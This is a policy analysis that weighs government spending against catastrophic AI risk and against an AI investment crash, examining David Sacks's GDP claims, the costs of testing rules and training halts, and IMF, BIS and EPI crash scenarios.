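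The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure may be a reasonable guess, but no data support it. They have better evidence for the pandemic measures. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so those measures would pay for themselves if they made a repeat one-fifth less likely. There has been no AI disaster on which to base a similar estimate.

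AI also accounts for only a small part of the package. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the AI spending needs its own justification. At the same cautious valuations, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. If the risk from AI over that decade is one in a hundred, the spending needs to reduce that risk by only about one part in 650. If the risk is one in a million, even eliminating it would be worth only about $650 million to the United States, far less than the $10 billion spent.

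Passing a cost-benefit test shows that a measure is worth its cost, but not that it should come before other measures. A rule that made a financial crisis less likely might also pass, and a government could then adopt both. Shulman and Thornley make a good case that governments neglect catastrophic risk, but they don't compare it with the risk of a recession.

### Is the danger too speculative?

The law professor John McGinnis thinks the case against regulating AI for existential risk at present is overwhelming. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that the risks are neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators couldn't tell which lines of research were dangerous. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that an international ban would be nearly impossible to verify. He would rather subsidise AI that poses no existential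 threat, which he thinks would also build knowledge of the dangers.

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin object to precaution more generally in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. They describe the precautionary principle as the view that whoever proposes a possibly harmful technology must first prove it safe. Their main example is genetically modified crops, which some countries banned despite a scientific consensus that they were safe. The bans raised food prices and, according to research they cite, led to thousands of deaths in African countries that delayed approval. But Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. By their reasoning,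 whether precaution makes sense for advanced AI depends on whether it is more like a nuclear reactor or a modified crop. They were confident that AI was more like the crop, but they were writing in 2019, when AI could do far less.

Druzin and colleagues reply with a milder version of the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Waiting for proof can mean waiting until the damage is done. As Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as opponents of precaution often do. Sunstein accepts a wide margin of safety when people face a possible catastrophe and can't put a probability on it, provided that regulators choose the cheapest effective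 means. An article in Lawfare adds that regulators struggled to quantify risks precisely in other fields before AI.

This reply answers the demand for certainty, but Druzin and colleagues take it too far when they rely on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero", since almost any disaster one can describe has a non-zero probability. They also want developers to prove their systems safe before release, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

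Another version of the objection concerns forecasting. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum essay, argues that forecasts are nearly useless for policy beyond about five years, and that estimates of extinction should start from the historical rate, which is zero. Any species still around to calculate that rate would get zero, so it is weak evidence about a new danger. The point about accuracy is stronger. If someone's best estimate is one in a million, the true figure could easily be a thousand times smaller, and spending based on it would be close to guesswork. But an estimate of one in a hundred can be ten times too high and still leave a risk that Shulman and Thornley's method would value at about $650 billion.

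McGinnis's practical objections hold at either probability. If regulators can't recognise dangerous research or check what other countries are doing, their rules won't work even if the risk is high, and their failure will do more harm. Regulators have more evidence than they did in 2022, since they can study incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but rival states still have difficulty verifying what each other are doing. However, McGinnis is objecting to particular rules, so someone who accepted all his points could still support funding safety research, as Shulman and Thornley do for AI.

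### Tiny chances of vast losses

Critics suspect that existential-risk arguments work like "Pascal's mugging", a problem Yudkowsky named after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God. In this problem, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with something far more valuable. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer. If you decide purely by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, he can always name a reward so large that you should hand over the wallet. The critics suspect that ten trillion lives serve the same purpose in existential-risk arguments.

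Physicists faced a real decision of roughly this kind before the first atomic bomb test, when some of them wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, believed that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

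Kent was mainly concerned with a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth over ten years was below two in a hundred million, and called this safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population and got a maximum of 120 expected deaths. He argued that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation, the risk should be no higher than about one in 10^15 per year, even if we place no value on future generations. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a new experiment's risk is that small. Kent's demand is logical, and it shows how strict a safety standard expected values can imply when everyone could die.

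So the size of the AI risk matters a great deal. The first two columns of results in this table assume that a catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive, and use the earlier example's figure of ten trillion future lives. The last column uses Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices and their threshold of five billion deaths.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among the living | Expected loss of future lives | Value to the US of removing the risk |
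|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 million | $650 million |
| One in a hundred | 80 million | 100 billion | $6.5 trillion |

If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected deaths among people alive today are about a fifth of the number killed on American roads each year. That would justify some research, but it wouldn't put AI ahead of road safety, let alone a likely recession. The risk looks overwhelming only if we count people not yet born, so the mugging objection is strong at that probability. If the chance is one in a hundred, the case for putting catastrophic risk first doesn't depend on counting them. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that, and most people consider this sensible.

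The table doesn't show which row is correct. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers AI doom less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, while Ord's estimate for this century is 10%. Someone who agrees with LeCun can accept all the ethical arguments and still reasonably put a crash first.

The prospect of vast payoffs can also be used to justify recklessness. Growiec and Prettner modelled a planner who weighs the growth that advanced AI might bring against the chance of extinction. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might refuse to build the technology if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The result can reverse if human wellbeing has no upper limit, because a chance of enormous wealth can then outweigh the chance that everyone dies. Anyone who distrusts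 arguments based on tiny chances of astronomical losses should be equally suspicious of those based on astronomical gains.

### Harms that are already here

Other critics would put present harms first. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* reports that supporters of the European Union's AI Act considered discrimination a greater threat than extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* says that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but also that AI labs will eventually have to deal with existential risk if they want to build systems as intelligent as people.

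Certainty doesn't make a harm any larger, so it isn't enough reason on its own to put a harm ahead of catastrophic risk. Even if a biased hiring program is certain to deny 1,000 people a job, a one in a hundred chance of killing eight billion people is plainly worse. If that chance were one in a million, the comparison would be much closer, and a government could reasonably choose to help the 1,000 applicants instead.

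The case for spending on present harms is stronger when people know how to fix them. An agency can test a hiring program for bias and order the company to remove any it finds. But nobody can be sure that a given safety project will lower the chance of an AI takeover. This objection still applies when the risk is one in a hundred, because a large danger is a reason to spend money only if the money reduces it.

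Brookings also argues that AI companies are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity. That has become harder to maintain since METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Safety research also takes time, so putting it off may mean starting too late.

This objection gives little support to those who fear a crash more than a catastrophe. The AI crash hasn't happened either, so Scherer is also asking governments to act on a forecast. Ranking harms by certainty would put biased software and polluted air ahead of both risks.

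## The case that slowing AI is itself the economic danger

Scherer wants tighter rules on AI companies' borrowing, while people who fear a catastrophe want tighter rules on what the companies build. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until March 2026, thinks holding the industry back would do serious economic damage. If he is right, a government trying to prevent a catastrophe could cause a recession.

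### Sacks's argument

Sacks denied that his November 2025 warning of a recession was a call for a bailout. He had based the warning on a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of the growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, in the first half of that year. FutureParty's *AI Investment Is Propping Up The Economy* reports this correctly, but Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) mistakenly gives the figure as nearly half of GDP itself. In a $34 trillion economy growing at 2% a year, half of GDP is $17 trillion, while half of the growth is $340 billion.

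Sacks went further on 3 May 2026, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had accounted for 75% of growth in the first quarter. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that Sacks, late in his time as adviser, attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth".

Some financial analysts also concluded that the economy depended heavily on AI. In a note quoted by Fortune (2025), Deutsche Bank wrote that the United States would be close to recession without AI investment. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm also quoted there, found that private investment was rising only because of AI.

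### Gross and net contributions

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, because the other categories include foreign goods. Suppose a company spends $100 on an American data centre, including $70 on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 (the gross contribution), imports rise by $70, and GDP rises by $30 (the net contribution). If the company cancelled the project, American output would fall by only $30, and foreign suppliers would lose the other $70.

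Growth depends on how much spending changes from one year to the next. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, that one also adds $30 to GDP but nothing to growth, because the previous year's GDP already included $30. AI investment can therefore stop contributing to growth without falling.

Sacks's 75% is a gross figure. Bove reproduces it from the official data. Investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development added 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%. These categories are broader than AI and include, for example, a drug company's laboratory work. By the same method, consumer spending added 1.08 points, or 54% of growth. The two shares can add up to 130% because the method does not subtract imports.

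The percentage also changes whenever statisticians revise total growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised first-quarter growth from 1.6% to 2.1%, mainly because imports were lower than previously estimated. The same 1.52 points would be 95% of growth before the revision and 72% after.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by three Federal Reserve Board economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), tracks AI investment with public data. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth after subtracting imports of computers and parts. That is about 35% of total growth, less than half of Sacks's share. Subtracting imports made an even bigger difference in late 2025, when it reduced AI investment's contribution from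 0.75 points to 0.14. The economy was then growing at about 0.5%, so AI accounted for 150% of growth before subtracting imports and 28% after.

Sacks also cited Morgan Stanley forecasts, which he read as AI adding 2.5% to growth in 2026 and more than 3% in 2027. According to *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP* (Suresh, 2026), the bank expected five companies to invest $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. Those sums are about 2.4% and 3.2% of American GDP, so Sacks seems to have mistaken the size of the spending for its contribution to growth. The companies' spending was set to nearly double in 2026, rising by about $400 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. If three-quarters of the increase went on imports, it would add only about 0.3% to GDP.

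### Why the estimates differ

The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* cites estimates that AI investment contributed roughly one percentage point to American growth over the whole of 2025, but it does not specify whether the estimates subtract imports. They probably do not, or they use a broad definition of AI. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 points on official figures, and at 0.6 points after correcting for equipment that Morningstar believes statisticians undercounted. Morningstar was arguing against the claim that imports had cancelled out the whole contribution.

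Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated how much the data-centre boom has enlarged the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, and finds that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the wealth effect of higher AI share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

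| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Net of imports? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | Share of growth | No | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Share of growth | Yes | About 35% |
| BIS | 2025 | Percentage points of growth | Not stated | About 1 |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Percentage points of growth | Yes | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Furman, data centres alone | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP | Yes | 0.3% |
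| Furman, with share prices | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP | Yes | 0.6% |

Sacks's 75% and Furman's 0.3% describe similar amounts of output. American statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate, so growth of 2% means that the economy grew by about 0.5% during the quarter. Even if we accept Sacks's figure and ignore imports, AI investment added three-quarters of that, or less than 0.4% of GDP. That is a useful addition in a slow quarter, but losing it would not come close to halting the economy.

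### How dependent is the economy?

Subtracting AI from the growth figures also assumes that nothing would have taken its place. Furman once published such a calculation himself, finding that the economy barely grew in early 2025 apart from data centres (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His 2026 simulation gives a much less alarming result, partly because it lets the rest of the economy adjust. He estimates that the boom and the rise in share prices have raised the Federal Reserve's interest rate by about 0.35 points, so without them borrowing would have been cheaper for everyone else.

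The economist Dean Baker thinks AI is taking workers and materials away from other industries. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), he cites computer equipment prices, which rose at an annual rate of 13.1% after falling for decades, and builders who can't find construction workers. Furman finds that spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. If AI is the reason, some of that building would come back after an AI slowdown, because electricians who couldn't get work on data centres would take jobs building factories.

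The weakness outside AI may have other causes, however. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, suggests that uncertainty about government policy may be one. If companies are delaying new factories because they can't predict tariffs, cheaper electricians won't lead them to build. The economy would then depend on AI more than Furman's model implies. Bivens gives an upper-end estimate that AI adds about one percentage point a year to growth, with 0.35 points coming from investment and 0.65 from spending by richer shareholders. Since he thinks the economy can sustain growth of slightly under 2%, he calls the loss of that point "halfway to recession".

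So Sacks is right that the economy depends on AI, though by much less than his figures suggest. But this dependence is a problem whether or not governments restrict AI. By the earlier arithmetic, the five big companies would have to raise their spending by another $400 billion every year to keep adding 0.3% to GDP. They can't do that indefinitely, so their contribution to growth will eventually shrink even without regulation. And if a reversal in AI investment would cause a recession, it would do so whether lenders stopped lending or a regulator stepped in. Anyone persuaded by Sacks should also worry about Scherer's loans.

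### The cost of testing and disclosure

Sacks was comparing against stopping AI, and most safety rules do far less than that. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a new model would bring in an extra $12 billion a year, a 30-day wait would cost its developer about $1 billion. Customers could keep using older models in the meantime.

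The framework has been less voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. Unpredictable enforcement can deter investment, so it could cost more than the 30 days. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

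Investment did not visibly suffer. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, nearly twice the rate of the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The government had first estimated 3.4%, and it revised the figure upwards partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it thought. This growth does not support the idea that a testing requirement puts the whole economy at risk, although one quarter is a short test and growth might have been higher without the framework.

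Testing becomes expensive when a model fails and its developer has to delay or abandon it. But that expense is hard to count against the rule, since the rule is meant to find dangerous models.

### The cost of limiting data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) attributes the opposition to utility bills, water use and air pollution. Few of these voters were trying to prevent a catastrophe, but their measures restrict the same construction that a safety moratorium would.

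A developer that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, so local limits mostly move or delay investment. National limits would cost more, and two of Furman's scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much. In one, data-centre spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, and the boom raises GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028. In the other, spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, and the gain is about 0.7%. A national cap that held building at current levels would therefore cost about 0.25% of GDP, or roughly $85 billion a year, by the end of 2028, and unemployment would be about 0.1 percentage points higher.

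The economic damage also depends on what the government limits. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers but only 10% of spending on construction, so cancelling $100 of construction removes about $90 of American output, while cancelling $100 of computers removes about $10. A government that wanted to restrain AI with the least harm to its own workers would therefore do better to limit chips than buildings, though in practice a company that can't build a data centre won't buy the chips for it.

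### The cost of a halt

A halt to frontier training is the measure closest to what Sacks describes. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices.

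Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what such a halt would cost. The nearest substitute is Furman's simulation of the boom reversing, in which data-centre spending falls back and the gains in AI share prices disappear. Growth is about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year would grow by 1.5% and then 1.75%, well short of a recession.

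A halt to training could do less damage than that, because companies also use data centres to run existing models for their customers and would still need to build more if demand kept rising. Demand has plenty of room to rise, as *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

It could also do much more damage. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to shocks, partly because economists fitted it to data from calm periods, and that it handles the financial system poorly. Investors have paid for profits they expect from AI models that don't exist yet. A court order forbidding those models would cut the value of AI companies overnight and could set off the crash that Scherer fears, which is the kind of event for which the Federal Reserve's model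 is least reliable.

A government that imposed a halt would at least know when it was coming. It could phase the halt in, warn banks and prepare extra public spending, which it couldn't do before an unexpected crash. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, though with inflation at 3.8% in October 2026 it might be slow to do so. A court order would allow much less time to prepare, so the nonprofits' lawsuit is a riskier route to a halt than legislation with a start date.

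### Benefits that arrive later

Sacks has a better argument about the long run. In his May post, he pointed out that investment figures count only the construction of what he called "token factories", not what people do with the AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. But they think large and lasting gains are likely.

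Those gains could easily be worth more than the construction boom. Suppose AI would raise annual productivity growth by half a percentage point for ten years, which is within the range of long-run estimates the BIS reports. A halt that delayed these gains by one year would leave GDP 0.5% lower in each of those ten years. At today's GDP, this adds up to about $1.7 trillion, several times what Furman's reversal would cost over its first two years.

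That figure is too high for a halt to frontier training alone, because firms could still learn to make better use of the models they already have. The loss would also differ from the one Sacks warned about. Incomes would rise more slowly, but nobody would lose a job because a productivity gain came a year late. Whether the delay was worth $1.7 trillion, or some fraction of that, would depend on how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe.

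## How likely an AI crash is and how much damage it would do

A court, a legislature or investors could end the AI boom. If shareholders and lenders decide that AI will earn less than they hoped, they can withdraw their money within weeks, and governments cannot control when that happens.

### How a crash would unfold

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble, discussed this danger at length in October 2026. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), writes that a crash could start if AI developers reported disappointing revenue or if an alarming incident with a frontier model shook investors' confidence. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, two IMF officials, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), add that rising interest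 rates on government bonds could lower AI share prices even if the companies did nothing wrong. When safe bonds pay more, distant profits are worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only $56 at 6%.

From there, the BIS describes a chain of losses that runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors lower their estimates of AI profits. Share prices fall, and lenders charge more or refuse to renew loans.
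2. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, cut their capital expenditure (capex).
3. Their suppliers lose orders. The engineering and construction firms that build data centres have weak finances, and some can't repay their debts.
4. Private lenders take losses, investors in their funds ask for their money back, and the funds stop making new loans.
5. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, so businesses with no connection to AI lose sales and lay off workers.

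The fifth step can begin on the same day as the first. The fourth step does the most to turn one industry's slump into a general recession, because private lenders also finance many small and medium-sized companies, which create a large share of new jobs. Direct-lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some funds that sell to ordinary savers already face heavy withdrawals. Many have also promised credit on demand, as Vamvakidis and Wu point out, so in a squeeze their borrowers and investors would draw money out at the same time.

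The chain can also stop early. In the week of the IMF meeting, worries about borrowing costs and AI profits pushed down chip makers' shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Two Australian data-centre companies also postponed their stock market listings. These details come from 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. No crash had followed by early December. The biggest companies also have a lot of cash, as a senior official at the credit-rating firm Moody's noted at the meeting, so they can keep building after lenders become unwilling to lend.

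### Companies that pay their own customers

Many AI companies own stakes in their customers, which would help losses spread. In circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler invests in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power from the investor. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to provide another $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre. OpenAI is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, so much of this money will return to Nvidia as sales.

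Nvidia's sales partly reflect its own investment, so they are not fully independent evidence of demand. This isn't necessarily dishonest, as carmakers also lend money to people who buy their cars, and Nvidia is delivering real chips. But if OpenAI ran short of money, Nvidia would lose a customer and its stake in OpenAI would lose value at the same time.

Vamvakidis and Wu reviewed 14 of these deals made since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. The promised revenue is about $450 billion more than the deals raised, and the borrowers must also repay the $650 billion. Both sums must come from customers outside the circle or from new investors. Wu calls the danger a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). One developer's failure could reduce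 its suppliers' expected revenue, the value of their stakes in it, and the value of the debt that financed the deals.

Lenders also have trouble working out how exposed they are. The BIS reports that companies disclose the terms poorly and may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Some hyperscalers rent data centres on long leases with exit clauses, so a builder expecting a tenant for fifteen years may keep it for only five.

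### Why sensible companies can overspend

Even sensible companies can invest too much if they believe that a few winners will take most of the market. BIS economists model this as a contest in which each company's chance of winning depends on how much it spends compared with its rivals.

A simpler textbook contest shows why this leads to waste. Five companies compete for future profits worth $1 trillion, and each gets a share equal to its share of total investment. If the other four spend $160 billion each, the fifth also does best by spending $160 billion. It then gets a fifth of the profits, $200 billion, and comes out $40 billion ahead. Spending $100 billion would leave it only $35 billion ahead, because its share would shrink too much. So the five spend $800 billion between them and keep $200 billion. If they had all spent a tenth as much, they would have divided the profits the same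 way and kept $920 billion.

If the prize halves after the five companies have spent their $800 billion, they get back $500 billion and lose $300 billion, even though each made the best choice available.

The BIS version adds debt and investments between the companies. In its bad case, AI is half as productive as expected and some of the financing disappears. The more the companies have committed, the less the industry has left after paying for its investment and debts, and it can fall short of covering them. The BIS considers total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, which may turn out to be too low. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by 凤凰网, expects the United States alone to spend over $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. He thinks this is more than the country spent on railways,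 the electricity grid or the internet.

The contest model is most convincing if AI companies are mainly taking customers from one another. If extra computing power brings in customers who are new to AI, or makes AI good enough to do new kinds of work, the prize grows with the investment and much less of the money is wasted. The rapid growth of AI revenue suggests that this is at least partly happening. The model doesn't estimate the probability of a crash, but it does show that investors aren't safer just because well-run companies are all making the same bet.

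### Can revenue catch up?

A data centre earns money for several years, so the common comparison of a year's AI revenue with a year's capex makes AI look worse than it is. A fairer test compares annual revenue with what the data centre must earn each year to pay for itself.

Morgan Stanley expected the five biggest spenders to invest $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each dollar invested must bring in about 26 cents a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The 2026 investment must then earn about $212 billion a year and the 2027 investment about $290 billion, or roughly $500 billion together. If running costs take half of revenue, annual sales must reach about $1 trillion.

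OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. If this doubles every year, it will reach $1 trillion in late 2029, while most of the equipment is still working. If it grows by 50% a year, which would be very fast in any other industry, it will reach $1 trillion in early 2032, after the chips bought in 2026 have worn out. Investors could make or lose a lot of money depending on the growth rate, even if the difference hardly matters to users of AI.

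This calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Some of the capex has nothing to do with AI, buildings last much longer than chips, and the money Google and Meta make by using AI to sell advertising isn't counted as AI revenue. But the calculation also leaves out everything the companies spent before 2026, and some chips may last only two or three years, which makes it too optimistic in other ways.

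The companies are borrowing to cover the gap, and the more they borrow, the less time they have to close it. Georgieva reports that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (those from borrowers with good credit ratings) rose from under 1% to 10% in two years.

### The odds

The official bodies that warn about a crash don't say how likely it is. The IMF modelled an AI bust but gave it no probability, and stressed that it wasn't a forecast. Its central forecast is that the American economy will grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the IMF evidently thinks the boom can cool without a recession.

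Twelve American recessions began between 1948 and 2026, which implies about a 15% chance of one starting in any given year and 28% over two years. These figures are a rough starting point for estimating the risk before considering AI.

The history of investment booms suggests that the chance is now higher. The BIS adds the electrification boom of the late 1920s to the canal, railway and dot-com booms, and all four ended in recession. But economists remember these booms because they ended badly, so the list is weak evidence of how often booms end that way. A fall in share prices also doesn't always bring a recession. American shares fell by about a third in 1987 and about a quarter in 2022, and the economy kept growing both times.

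Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance of an AI crash within two years, and that half of such crashes would cause a recession, should raise the 28% to about 40%. Both inputs are guesses, and nobody has the data to make much better ones. Even someone who thinks an AI crash is impossible should expect a recession fairly soon compared with most disasters, because recessions are common.

### What households would stop buying

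Most Americans don't work for AI companies, so a crash would reach many of them through the stock market. EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing from the Economic Policy Institute, estimates the effect in four steps:

1. American shares cost about 40 times the companies' annual earnings. If this ratio fell to 30, slightly above its average from 1989 to 2019, prices would fall by a quarter.
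2. Households own about $40 trillion in shares, so they would lose $10 trillion.
3. People cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose.
4. Spending would therefore fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP.

EPI thinks this would be a serious drag on growth but probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. It might not happen if earnings grew enough. At today's prices, the price-to-earnings ratio would fall to 30 if earnings rose by a third.

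The estimate could also be too low, because prices can fall below a sensible level. The S&P 500 index lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002. A fall of that size today would destroy $20 trillion of household wealth and cut spending by 1.3% of GDP. The BIS adds that household share wealth has more than doubled relative to income since 2010, so people may react more strongly than they did in earlier crashes.

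EPI's $200 billion figure also leaves out the fall in capital spending. If the five biggest companies halved their 2026 capital spending, they would cut about $400 billion. Perhaps three-quarters of that spending goes on imports, so American output would fall by only about 0.3% of GDP. Adding this to EPI's figure gives a loss of nearly 1% of GDP, or about 1.6% with the larger fall in share prices.

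Neither shock alone would end growth in an economy expanding at 2.3%. But spending would fall further, because builders and waiters who lose work also spend less. If each dollar of lost spending led to another 50 cents of losses elsewhere, the larger shock would reach 2.4% of GDP and growth would stop. Lower interest rates would offset some of this. The damage could be much worse if lenders stopped lending to healthy companies, which these estimates don't include.

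An AI crash would cause a recession if share prices fell very far or if the losses spread through lending. A moderate fall that hurt mainly shareholders would probably cause a bad year for the economy but not a recession.

### The official scenarios

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) appeared in October. 凤凰网 describes three AI scenarios. In the most optimistic, AI raises productivity and produces strong growth with little inflation. In another, AI works, but chip makers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a time and the gains come later.

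In the third scenario, a crash, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027. If it would otherwise have expected the same for 2028, the full reduction would still leave world growth at about 2.1%, with some countries in recession.

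Countries that sell AI equipment have a lot to lose, because the fall in imports that would soften the blow to American output would also cut their exports. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that the IMF had just raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware. World growth has also become very concentrated. In April, 54 countries accounted for 95% of it, and by October only 32 did.

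A separate IMF exercise tested whether banks could survive a severe downturn. In general they could, but banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and a bank that is short of it usually lends less. The test measures how strong banks are in general, but not how much AI debt they hold, because the IMF did not design it around an AI crash.

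| Source | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPI | Share prices fall by a quarter | US spending falls by 0.65% of GDP |
| Furman | Data-centre spending falls back and AI share gains disappear | US growth is 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
| IMF, growth scenario | AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence | World growth is up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |
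| Vamvakidis and Wu, bank test | A general severe downturn | Banks with 22% of assets fall below required capital |
| BIS, contest model | AI is half as productive and some financing disappears | The AI industry as a whole can lose money |

Furman's result is the mildest partly because he used a Federal Reserve model that handles the financial system poorly. The IMF's figure is its worst case for the year and covers the whole world. None of these results is close to the Great Depression, though official bodies have a poor record of predicting how bad a financial crisis will be.

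### Another 2001 or another 2008?

The dot-com boom ended in 2001 with one of the mildest American recessions since the Second World War, whereas the housing crash of 2008 nearly brought down the financial system.

| | 2001 | 2007 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fall in GDP | Under 1% | About 4% |
| Peak unemployment | 6.3% | 10% |
| Time for employment to regain its old peak | About 4 years | Over 6 years |

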